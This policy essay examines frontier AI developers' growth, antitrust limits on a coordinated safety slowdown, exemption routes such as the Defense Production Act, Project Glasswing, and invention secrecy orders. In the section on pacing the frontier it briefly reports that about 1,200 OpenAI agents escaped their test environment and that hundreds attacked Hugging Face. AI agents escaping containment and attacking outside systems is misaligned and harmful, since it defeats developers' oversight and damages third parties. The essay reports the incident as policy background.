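The usual measure of an AI developer's growth is its run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A company that earns $4 billion in a month has a run rate of $48 billion, even if it earned much less in the previous eleven months. All the run rates in the table are unaudited. The early figures come from The News International's *OpenAI annualized revenue hits $25 billion milestone amid global adoption surge* (2026). Most of the summer 2026 figures come from Financial Express's *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates* (2026) and Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026). Anthropic's latest figures come from NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*.

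| Company | Date | Run rate | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | End of 2025 | $21.4 billion | Press report; the chief financial officer said more than $20 billion |
| OpenAI | End of February 2026 | $25 billion | Press report |
| OpenAI | August 2026 | More than $40 billion | Unnamed sources |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | About $50 billion | One unnamed source |
| Anthropic | End of 2025 | About $9 billion | Press report |
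| Anthropic | May 2026 | More than $47 billion | The company |
| Anthropic | End of July 2026 | About $65 billion | The company, according to Business Today |
| Anthropic | 30 September 2026 | About $71 billion | The company |
| Anthropic | End of October 2026 | About $81 billion | The company |

OpenAI's figures are less reliable. In late September the press reported a run rate of nearly $70 billion. Business Today explains that OpenAI had told investors its revenue was up 70%, and the investors wrongly applied this increase to the $40 billion reported in August. The two companies also calculate their run rates differently, so even correct figures are only roughly comparable.

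Anthropic's booked revenue is more reliable, because the company had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public in November 2026. American rules require auditors to check the annual accounts in a prospectus, but usually not the quarterly ones. Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash pile* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports revenue of $11.56 billion for the second quarter of 2026 and $16.96 billion for the third.

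### How much a developer could grow during a case

The Google case took 4.87 years from the complaint to the decision on remedies. In that time, a company that doubled its revenue every year would grow about 29-fold (2^4.87). Google's parent company, Alphabet, grew much more slowly. Its annual revenue a little more than doubled, from $183 billion in 2020, when the government sued, to just over $400 billion in 2025, when the court decided on remedies.

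Recent growth at OpenAI and Anthropic gives far higher numbers:

| Growth assumed | Multiple after one year | Multiple after 4.87 years |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue doubles every year | 2 | 29 |
| OpenAI's run rate, end of 2025 to September 2026 | 3.1 | About 250 |
| Anthropic's revenue, second to third quarter of 2026 | 4.6 | About 1,740 |
| Anthropic's revenue, 2024 to 2025 | 11.9 | About 170,000 |

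The larger multiples are impossible as forecasts. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $68 billion a year, and 1,740 times that is about $118 trillion. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) cites a World Bank estimate that the world economy was that size in 2025. Revenue and economic output measure different things, but one company can't collect the whole world's income.

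Anthropic's growth has also begun to slow. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, after 144% in the second. Lower prices and contract discounts cost the company about $600 million in revenue between the two quarters. It also had to rent computing power at short notice, which costs much more than long-term capacity. This helped push it back into an operating loss.

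More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, already spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, according to CNA's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). Further growth among these companies depends mostly on existing customers spending more. The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that customers might instead cut their spending or move to cheaper or open-source models.

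A more cautious calculation assumes that Anthropic's revenue grows by 360% in the first year, the third-quarter pace, and that the growth rate then halves every year, to 180%, 90% and so on. After 4.87 years, the company would be about 42 times as large, with annual revenue of $2.9 trillion. If the growth rate fell by three-quarters every year, the company would still be about 11 times as large. A court would therefore face a very different company at the end of the case, even if growth slowed sharply.

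None of these figures measures monopoly power. If every developer grew 42-fold, their market shares would stay the same. The market leader can also change quickly. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's run rate was more than twice Anthropic's. Nine months later, Anthropic was well ahead, even allowing for some difference in how the two companies count revenue. If the government had sued OpenAI as the market leader in January 2026, OpenAI would have been the second-largest company by September, long before any trial.

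### Too late, or no longer needed?

One view of the Google case is that the remedy came too late. Google kept its default contracts during the case and could spend the profits on AI. The states argue that unless Google is banned from paying for default placement, it stays "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (quoted in Dreid, 2026, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Some rivals, academics and advocacy groups have told the appeals court that the remedies leave Google able to dominate both search and AI (Koenig, 2026, *Search Rival, Advocates Back DOJ Against Google In DC Circ*). Google replies that it earned its position.

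The opposite view is that new technology made the remedy less necessary. Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition* argues that innovation in search went ahead without a court order. OpenAI says that more than a billion people use its products every week, a number it reached without Google's data. TikTok took users from Meta while the FTC was still preparing its case. On this view, a break-up designed for the market of 2020 could have done harm by 2025.

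The Meta case supports this view better than the Google case. TikTok belongs to ByteDance, a Chinese company independent of Meta. Google, however, is a leading developer of the AI that is supposed to threaten its search business, and it can use its search profits to pay for Gemini, so AI may weaken Google's search monopoly without making Google much less powerful.

For a frontier developer, the answer depends on whether rivals' research also speeds up. If it does, a rival can overtake the leader, as Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue, while the court is still hearing evidence. If it doesn't, waiting makes the problem worse. The government would have to decide whether to sue before it knew which was happening. A change of leader also does little to contain AI developers if the lead only passes among the same few companies, because none of them becomes more open to public review.

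### Orders before the end of a case

An American court can issue a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the case ends. The plaintiff normally has to show that it will probably win and will otherwise suffer harm that a later judgment can't repair. The court also weighs the harm to each side and the public interest. Judges often decide these requests within months in merger cases, but they rarely grant them in monopolisation cases, where market definition and exclusionary conduct are harder to prove quickly.

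In 1997, the Justice Department accused Microsoft of breaking an earlier consent decree by requiring PC makers to take Internet Explorer with Windows. Just 52 days later, a judge issued an injunction ordering Microsoft to stop. An appeals court overturned the injunction the following June, partly because the judge had not given Microsoft proper notice that he was considering it.

In November 2024, Elon Musk asked for an injunction against OpenAI in his suit over its change to a for-profit company. He claimed, among other things, that OpenAI had discouraged investors from funding its rivals. The judge refused in March 2025 for lack of evidence but offered an early trial on part of the case, which took place about a year later, in spring 2026. Early trials can help the government too. Its monopolisation case against Google over advertising technology went to a Virginia court known for its speed,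 which ruled against the company after 27 months. The case over Google's search business took more than 45 months to reach the same stage.

The European Commission can order interim measures in urgent competition cases if it has preliminary evidence of a violation and there is a risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition. In 2019 it used this power for the first time in 18 years, ordering the chip maker Broadcom to stop enforcing exclusivity terms in contracts with six customers. The order came 112 days after the Commission opened its investigation. At Anthropic's third-quarter pace, a company would grow by about 60% in that time. China's regulator took about as long to finish its whole case against the online retailer Alibaba, though under much weaker judicial review.

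European authorities have since taken up a case involving AI. In October 2025 Meta announced that it would bar general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT from the WhatsApp service that businesses use to reach customers, but keep its own assistant, Meta AI, on WhatsApp. In December, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms while it investigated, and in February 2026 the Commission told Meta that it was considering interim measures as well. The case suited a fast order because Meta had announced a specific change, other companies were about to lose access, and suspending the change kept things as they were.

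An injunction and interim measures both require a probable violation, so neither can be used against a developer merely for growing by improving its models. These orders could protect rivals from an exclusive contract or a sudden loss of computing power, but they could not stop a developer's private research.

A pending case can also restrain a company before the court orders anything, as IBM's decision to charge separately for software suggests. Shortly before the 2025 remedies trial, Google wrote to phone makers to confirm that they could install other companies' AI products. But it had started paying Samsung to install Gemini only three months earlier, so the case changed the terms of Google's deals more than its strategy. A developer facing a similar suit would probably avoid exclusive contracts and stop buying rivals, but it could spend the money it saved on training its next model.

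## Does antitrust law stop AI developers from slowing down together?

A developer can slow down its own research without breaking antitrust law, but if it agrees with rivals that they will all slow down, it may violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Section 1 applies even to companies without monopoly power, so two developers that each have a tenth of the market could be liable for such an agreement.

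Courts cannot quickly slow a company's private research, but the leading developers could slow theirs within days by agreeing to do so. Such a pact would also let a handful of companies set the technology's pace. Violating Section 1 of the Sherman Act can be a crime, with up to ten years in prison for the people responsible, although the Justice Department normally prosecutes only secret price fixing, bid rigging and market division. Private plaintiffs who win collect three times their losses.

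### What counts as an agreement

Plaintiffs have to show that companies committed themselves to a common plan. Parallel conduct, in which competitors merely do the same thing, isn't enough. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused the regional phone companies created by the AT&T break-up of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court rejected the suit because each company had its own reasons to stay in its territory, and the customers had alleged too little to suggest an agreement.

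By the same reasoning, OpenAI and Google have not conspired if OpenAI stops a training run after an accident and Google then stops one of its own for fear of a similar accident. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) sees little antitrust risk in a truly voluntary pause, even one made under public pressure.

But an agreement doesn't have to be written or secret. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients. It asked them to make cheaper cinemas raise their ticket prices, and the distributors largely complied. The Supreme Court let the trial judge infer a conspiracy, since each distributor knew that the others had received the proposal and that it would work only if they all took part.

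An invitation to collude can be illegal even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 the FTC settled with Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupons, which had described on a call with investors how it would end a price war with its only rival. The FTC did not have to show that the rival had agreed, because the FTC Act covers invitations to collude.

### Why courts distrust joint limits on output

Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason. The plaintiff has to show that the agreement harms competition, and the defendants can answer that it also benefits competition. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the benefit in a less restrictive way. Some agreements, including those to fix prices, divide up markets or limit output, are illegal per se, which means the court condemns them without hearing any justification.

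Limiting output has much the same effect as fixing prices, because customers bid up the price of whatever remains on sale. A joint slowdown in AI would instead harm quality and innovation, because subscribers would pay the same fee for a model that improved more slowly.

Felstead thinks there is a considerable risk that courts would treat a contract to pause research as per se illegal. He notes that courts have hesitated to apply the per se rule in two situations. One is when an industry's product can't exist without some restraint, as in college football, where the teams have to agree on the rules. AI developers can't easily claim this, since each can make and sell a model alone. Courts may also hold back when they have little experience with a type of agreement, which is a better argument for an AI safety pause.

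The Justice Department has challenged an agreement to slow innovation before. In January 1969 it sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that since 1953 they had agreed not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls, and had also agreed on when to install certain devices. The companies denied breaking the law but accepted a consent decree later that year. The technology they allegedly delayed would have made cars less harmful, so the case is a warning that a pact on the pace of research can slow safety work too.

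### The engineers' safety defence

The Supreme Court ruled in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) that a safety motive does not excuse a restraint on competition. The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that bidding on price would tempt engineers to cut corners in designing buildings and bridges, which would endanger the public.

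The Court did not ask whether this was true, because the policy behind the Sherman Act, Justice John Paul Stevens wrote, "precludes inquiry into the question whether competition is good or bad". Congress had already decided that competition was good, so anyone who wanted an exception had to ask Congress. The society could still adopt ethical rules that promoted competition, but it could not stop its members from competing on price.

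The claim that competition makes AI developers careless closely resembles the engineers' argument. The Court's reasoning did not depend on the size of the danger or on whether other rules existed, though the cases differ in both. Engineers had to follow building codes and state licensing rules, while AI developers face few comparable requirements. Even if a court judged an AI pause under the rule of reason, the developers would have to defend it by its effects on competition. They might say that common tests let customers compare models, or that a reputation for safety enlarges the market, but these arguments support testing better than they support stopping research.

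European law leaves a little more room for such agreements. Article 101 of the EU treaty forbids agreements that restrict competition, but exempts those that promote technical or economic progress if customers get a fair share of the benefit, the restriction is indispensable and enough competition remains. The Commission's 2023 guidelines accept benefits to society at large if the people who receive them substantially overlap with the product's customers. Developers could argue that a slowdown qualifies because avoiding a catastrophe would help nearly everyone. But they would have to overcome a 2021 decision in which the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. China's Anti-Monopoly Law bans agreements that restrict the development of new technology, but also exempts some agreements in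 the public interest.

### The call to "pace the frontier"

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped their test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, OpenAI then paused some of its training. The same month, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone. They called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

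On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted developers to take enough time to test and secure their most capable models before selling them or using them to train successors, but he did not ask for a moratorium. He first proposed putting independent evaluators such as METR inside the companies, with access similar to an employee's. Further steps involved coordination within the industry and between countries.

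Amodei acknowledged the antitrust problem, writing that the government did not have to join the developers' talks but would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceX's Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably that day. Altman added that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation to begin.

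On 18 September four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. They argue that a joint slowdown makes subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They don't object to a company slowing down by itself. They also accept that the companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

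The court's first reported ruling was procedural and did not decide whether the companies made an illegal agreement. SpaceXAI tried to separate its part of the case from the others and invoked arbitration, which the subscribers opposed in October (Koenig, 2026). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that the judge refused to separate SpaceXAI's part.

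### How strong is the subscribers' case?

The exchange on 12 September looks somewhat like the letter in *Interstate Circuit*. Every rival could read Amodei's proposal, which made most sense if they all joined, and several quickly welcomed it. Altman's remark about starting without an exemption also helps the subscribers.

But the public replies supported an idea without committing anyone to a plan. They included no date for a pause, no limit on training, and no list of models to hold back. If the rivals promised only to admit outside evaluators, they gave up some privacy but did not agree to reduce output. The July statement is also weak evidence of a conspiracy, because employees signed it to ask the government to act. The law protects such requests, although a court can still use them as evidence of a company's motives.

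It's also unclear whether anyone lost anything. METR's review, which ran until the end of October, found that Anthropic was improving its models faster than before. OpenAI paused some training, but it started before Amodei's essay, and its own agents' attack on Hugging Face gave it a reason to act alone. Subscribers seeking damages must show that an agreement, rather than an accident or a technical problem, made their service worse.

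Even a successful claim might cost the companies little. Suppose ten million subscribers pay $20 a month, and a slowdown makes the service worth 5% less to them. They would lose $10 million a month, and the companies would owe them $30 million once damages are tripled. Anthropic alone earns more than 200 times that in a month, at its October run rate. The companies would probably worry more about an order forbidding future cooperation or having to hand over their internal messages.

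The case looks weak on the public evidence, but private messages that set a common schedule would make it much stronger. Two of the defendants are also opponents in another lawsuit, in which Musk's companies are still suing OpenAI over its iPhone deal with Apple. This makes a broad conspiracy less plausible but doesn't rule out an agreement on one subject.

Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that on 12 November a group of nonprofits asked a California court to stop the companies from developing more advanced models. The nonprofits rely on state law against unfair business practices and describe the technology as a public nuisance. If the court ordered all five companies to stop, they would not need an agreement with each other, because they would be obeying the order.

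### The dispute over an exemption

Developers want legal certainty because each has a reason not to slow down first. Suppose each of two developers gains 5 if both race, 8 if both slow down, 10 if it races while the other slows down, and 2 if it slows down alone. Racing is then better for each whatever its rival does, so both race and get 5 when they could have had 8. A binding agreement to slow down would solve this problem.

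A cartel has the same payoffs. Two petrol stations earn the most together when neither undercuts the other, but each is tempted to cheat. Drivers lose from the petrol cartel, whereas people outside the AI companies might gain from a slowdown. Under *Professional Engineers*, a court can't approve a pact to slow down just because it believes those people would gain more than customers would lose.

The agencies have also made the law less clear. In December 2024 they withdrew guidelines on competitor collaborations that had been in force since 2000. Those guidelines included a safety zone: the agencies would not normally challenge a collaboration whose members together held no more than 20% of the market. The zone never covered agreements that were illegal per se. The agencies asked for comments on new guidelines in February 2026 but had not issued any after the comment period closed in May,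 according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. An economics research group proposed a 25% threshold for joint research. The four companies in the subscribers' suit would very likely exceed both limits if they acted together.

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, complained that withdrawing the old guidelines had left businesses "in the dark", but he distrusts the request for an exemption. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said in September, as quoted by Mondaq. In business, a moat is a lasting protection against competitors. Costly safety rules might keep out start-ups, and an exemption would let established developers agree among themselves.

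The developers' other aims give Ferguson's suspicion some support. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* reports that they also want a safe harbour so they can cooperate against distillation, the training of a cheaper model on a better model's answers. Joint action against companies that use fraudulent accounts for this may be reasonable, but distillation helps followers catch up, so blocking it would also protect the leaders' position. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

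Other current and former officials think the law already allows legitimate safety work. Lina Khan, who led the FTC before Ferguson, said existing laws could deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, argued that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products and that antitrust law doesn't forbid genuine collaboration on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the division, invited any developer with a specific concern to a meeting. A company that wants to share a security warning can take reassurance from these statements, but they don't cover everything Amodei asked for, because none of the officials said that the leading developers could lawfully agree to slow down.

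Before his essay, senators had already secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill, according to Gold (2026) in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. By October, the developers still did not have the protection they wanted. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that companies had by then asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown.

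Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's small survey, *AI & Antitrust* (2026), opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One warned that industries have often used safety to justify standards that hurt competitors. The Manhattan Institute proposes giving developers the safe harbour only if they regularly release capable open-weight models that pass independent risk tests. This would preserve some competition, but a dangerous model could spread if the tests failed to catch it.

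### Which joint acts are risky?

The legal risk rises as each developer gives up more of its freedom. The table assumes that the companies have no exemption.

| Joint act | What a developer gives up | Likely legal treatment | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing technical data on threats | Secrecy about attacks and weaknesses | Rule of reason | Low |
| Using common safety tests | Little, if the results bind nobody | Rule of reason | Low to moderate |
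| Applying common release thresholds | The choice to sell a model that fails | Uncertain; depends on the design | High |
| Pausing research or releases by agreement | Its freedom to train or sell models | Possibly illegal per se | Highest |

Threat data might include a prompt that defeats several companies' safeguards, or technical traces left by a group of hackers. Companies can exchange this data without revealing their prices, training budgets or launch dates. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, has had an information-sharing arrangement since 2025.

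Shared tests are also fairly safe under antitrust law, as long as each company decides for itself what to do with the results. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. The risk is that a company helps design a test its competitors will fail. In 1980 steel companies recruited 230 people to join the National Fire Protection Association and vote against approving plastic pipes for electrical wiring. They won by 394 votes to 390. A jury later found they had violated the Sherman Act, and the Supreme Court ruled against them in *Allied Tube* (1988), even though many local governments adopted the association's standards as law.

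A release threshold prevents a developer from selling a model that fails a test. Felstead examines a plan by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett under which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then pause work on similar models until someone has investigated the danger and put safeguards in place. In one version, all the companies hire the same independent auditor. Felstead thinks that objective tests and an auditor with no discretion would help the companies argue for the rule of reason. But one developer's failed test would still hold up other developers' products, which makes the arrangement look like a joint limit on output. A threshold that affected only the model that failed would be easier to defend.

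An agreed pause carries the highest antitrust risk because it limits output directly. OpenAI's charter includes a similar promise. OpenAI says it will stop competing with a responsible competitor that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, and will start helping that project. Felstead points out that OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing, but it could hardly help a rival without some kind of agreement.

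A pause among American developers would also have limits unrelated to antitrust law. If the leaders stopped for six months while everyone else continued at the same pace, open-weight models would close their four-month gap before the pause ended. Customers could then switch to those models, so the pause would harm consumers less, but the world would also be less safe than the pause's supporters hoped. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, objected that a framework without China "is not quite global".

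### Project Glasswing

Security work can raise antitrust questions even if nobody agrees to slow down. One example is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a consortium that uses Anthropic's Mythos model to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. According to aicentral, a commentary newsletter, members share sensitive technical information and get access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considers much more capable than any public model. A ProMarket article argued in April that the arrangement could violate Section 1, and that AI companies have exaggerated security risks before to justify restricting their models.

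The antitrust risk depends largely on who controls Glasswing's membership. A company is generally free to choose its customers, so Anthropic can generally decide on its own who may use its model. But if the members jointly exclude a competitor, a court could treat this as a boycott. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court said that expulsion from a buying group was not automatically illegal unless the group had market power or exclusive access to something competitors needed. A security company shut out of Glasswing might argue that it now needs Mythos to compete.

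Anthropic has a good reason for limiting access, since a model that finds weaknesses for defenders can also find them for attackers. It could answer much of the criticism by publishing its membership criteria and admitting qualified competitors of existing members. The critics have so far identified a way the project could harm competition but have not shown that it has done so.

### Legal routes to cooperation

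Holland & Knight suggests that the National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers partial protection. Companies that notify the government of a joint research project can limit private plaintiffs to recovering their actual losses, and courts must judge the project under the rule of reason. The act suits joint safety research much better than a pause, because it generally doesn't protect agreements that restrict members' other research. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller also thinks developers have more room for safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

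The companies could also describe their plan in detail to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. A favourable letter lowers the risk of a government suit, but the department can change its mind, and states or subscribers can still sue. Officials can respond quickly if they want to. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the agencies aimed to answer urgent requests within seven days of receiving the necessary information.

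Antitrust agencies can reassure a whole industry at once with a policy statement. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Their statement covered technical material, such as signs of an attack and ways to defend against it, but not competitive information, such as prices and business plans. Woodward alluded to this statement as a possible model for AI safety. Mondaq notes that it would not settle whether companies may coordinate their release dates or pace of development. A 2015 law went further and exempted the sharing of cyber threat information from antitrust law. Congress wrote the exemption to expire in September 2025, so its protection since then has depended on extensions.

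Developers can ask the government to slow all of them down. The Supreme Court held in *Noerr* (1961) and *Pennington* (1965) that companies may jointly petition the government, even for rules that would hurt their competitors. Once a valid law requires a pause, a company that obeys it doesn't violate Section 1. But petitioning doesn't protect a private agreement that takes effect before the government decides.

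### Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 offers stronger protection. It lets the President, or an official acting for him, invite companies to form a voluntary agreement when conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence. A company that acts within the agreement has a defence against antitrust claims, including private ones, unless it acted to violate antitrust law. Section 708 is permanent, unlike many other parts of the act.

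The government has to supervise these agreements. It normally announces meetings in advance, and the Attorney General and the FTC chairman can attend or send someone. An official keeps a full transcript. The Attorney General must also find that the companies couldn't achieve the agreement's purpose without an agreement or with a less anticompetitive one. Each agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it. These conditions would give the public much more control than a private pact between developers would.

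The procedure can work faster than an antitrust case. The Federal Emergency Management Agency held the first meeting on a pandemic agreement in May 2020, and the agreement took effect on 17 August. It let companies coordinate the manufacture and distribution of medical supplies. Governments have used similar agreements to secure oil tankers and cargo ships for the armed forces. These agreements all helped the country get more of something it needed, so an agreement to develop AI more slowly would be a new use of the act. Opponents could argue that it weakens national defence.

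The main obstacle to using Section 708 to slow down advanced AI is political. President Trump or his officials would first have to treat the technology as a threat, and Trump has called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX". An administration that took the threat seriously could still keep the public out, because the act lets officials close meetings and withhold records that contain government secrets or confidential business information. An agreement about frontier models would probably involve both kinds of information.

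## What can an invention secrecy order reach inside an AI company?

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the US government forbid a company from disclosing an invention, even one the company funded itself. The company doesn't have to have broken any law or have any market power. The act therefore seems to reach private research that antitrust law does not cover, but it applies only when someone files for a patent.

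A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, usually until 20 years after the application. In return, the owner has to describe the invention in enough detail for a skilled person to make and use it. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) publishes most applications after 18 months, so foreign armies could learn how to build a new weapon from its patent application. An invention secrecy order prevents this by forbidding disclosure of the invention and withholding the patent.

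### How the government imposes an order

The USPTO screens every patent application against a list of sensitive technologies that defence agencies supply. The current list is secret, but Nestor's 2026 law review article *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* compares two earlier editions. The 1971 list includes chemical warfare agents, inflatable boats and solar generators. The government released the 2009 list with almost everything except the broad headings blacked out. One of those headings is computers, so an AI developer can guess that officials might look at its application, but can't tell which methods would worry them.

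Only a few dozen of the USPTO's roughly 10,000 employees do this work, former Commissioner of Patents Robert Stoll said in a court declaration quoted in IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025). The office receives about 600,000 applications a year.

The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent* sets two thresholds. If the Commissioner thinks that disclosure *might* harm national security, he lets the Defense Department, the Energy Department or another designated agency inspect the application. If the agency concludes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the Commissioner must issue a secrecy order. When the government has a property interest in the invention, for instance because it paid for the research, the agency with that interest can get an order on the lower "might" threshold.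 This rule could apply to a developer that discovered something under a defence contract.

The act doesn't define national security. Nestor notes that official lists of threats include bioweapons, cyberattacks, AI and the theft of intellectual property. In 2012 the USPTO asked for comments on withholding patents that could harm the country's economic security, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*. The idea, which did not become law, would have covered commercially valuable AI methods with no military use.

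USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2025) describes the three kinds of secrecy orders. The counts cover new orders that the Defense Department requested in fiscal year 2024.

| Kind of order | What it does | New orders |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1, with a permit for filing in certain countries | Controls disclosures that would amount to illegal exports, but leaves the information as usable as possible | 145 |
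| Type 2, for classified information | Makes the applicant treat classified data in the application like any other classified material | 103 |
| Type 3, general | Covers cases that the other two don't fit | 102 |

### Renewal, appeal and penalties

An order lasts for up to a year, but the agency can renew it any number of times by confirming that the national interest still requires it. During a war, orders stay in force until a year after the fighting ends, and during a declared national emergency, they stay in force until six months after the emergency ends. While an order is in force, the USPTO keeps examining the application but does not grant the patent.

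An applicant can ask the USPTO to lift or change the order, or to permit a particular disclosure. The USPTO passes the request to a defence agency, which decides. An applicant can also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. The act offers no way to ask a court to lift the order, so only executive branch officials can reverse it under the act. The USPTO expects only about five requests a year to lift an order and 20 to change one or permit a disclosure, although thousands of orders are in force.

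Anyone who knows of an order and deliberately discloses the invention risks a fine of up to $10,000 and up to two years in prison. The USPTO can also treat the invention as abandoned, in which case the applicant loses the patent and any claim to compensation. The fine would be trivial for a frontier developer, but its researchers would take the prison term seriously.

The act also stops inventors from avoiding the screening by filing abroad first. If an invention was made in the United States, they need a licence to file in another country until six months after they file their American application. The American application counts as a request for this licence. The USPTO also expects nearly 7,000 requests a year from people who want a fast licence without filing in the United States first, and 144 requests for a retroactive licence from people who filed abroad without one by mistake. None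 of these rules requires anyone to apply for a patent.

### Who receives the orders

There were 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of fiscal year 2024, according to USPTO figures reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. New orders rose from 45 in 2020 to 125 in 2023, then almost tripled to 356 in 2024. The Navy asked for 168 of the new orders in 2024 and the Air Force for 113. The government lifted 40 orders that year. IPWatchdog gives the usual number of new orders as about 50 a year, which fits 2020 and 2021 but not the years since.

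Newer figures come from less reliable sources. *Your patent sucks* (Hansen, 2026), a video talk by a patent attorney, gives a total of 6,543 orders in force. Breaking Silence Press, a website that calls for reform of the act, gives the same total and attributes it to the Federation's data. If that figure is right, the number of orders in force has grown much more slowly since 2024.

Most orders cover inventions by the government or its contractors. The rest, nicknamed John Doe orders, fall on private inventors and companies with no government involvement. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) counted 43 John Doe orders in 2018 and called the category constitutionally suspect. From 2020 to 2024, they made up 76 of the 674 new orders, or about 11%. None were issued in 2024, so that year's sharp rise in orders came from the armed forces keeping more of their own and their contractors'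 inventions secret, rather than reaching further into private research. Hansen counts 18 John Doe orders for 2025.

The statistics on secrecy orders aren't broken down by technology, so outsiders can't tell how many concern AI. In 2021, Fischer and colleagues thought there was some chance that the government had already used secrecy orders for AI in isolated cases.

### A training method that cuts costs tenfold

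Suppose a developer without government funding finds a training method that cuts the cost of a $1 billion model to $100 million. If costs halve every eight months, the rate Goldstein and Salib cite, ordinary progress would take about 27 months to produce the same tenfold saving (8 × log₂ 10). The government's options depend on what the developer does first with the method.

If the developer publishes the method, competitors everywhere can start copying it that day. The government can't use the act to stop a paper or a blog post, because there is no patent application to put under an order. The developer can still apply for an American patent within a year of publishing, but an order would then protect little because the method would already be public. In 1979 the head of the National Security Agency, which had recently obtained an order on a private invention, said that if the inventor had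 published in a journal, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order".

If the developer applies for a patent first, officials can read the method and forbid its disclosure. Only this one of the three choices gives the act any force, but it is unattractive to the developer. Patents often take two years or more to arrive, by which time the method may be out of date. A patent on a training method is also hard to enforce, since competitors train their models in their own data centres, where the patent's owner can't see which methods they use.

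If the developer keeps the method as a trade secret, it files no patent application and the act doesn't apply. It can sue people who steal the method, but not a competitor that discovers it independently. It also risks losing the secret when researchers change jobs. Because the technology ages so quickly, a few months of secrecy may be worth more than a patent granted after the method has lost its value.

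| Developer's choice | What outsiders can read | The government's power under the act | How competitors get the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish first | The whole method, immediately | Practically none | They copy it |
| Apply for a patent | The application, after about 18 months, unless there is an order | It can forbid disclosure and withhold the patent | They read it and buy a licence or, under an order, have to rediscover it |
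| Keep a trade secret | Nothing | None | They rediscover it, or it leaks |

### Can the developer keep using a secret method?

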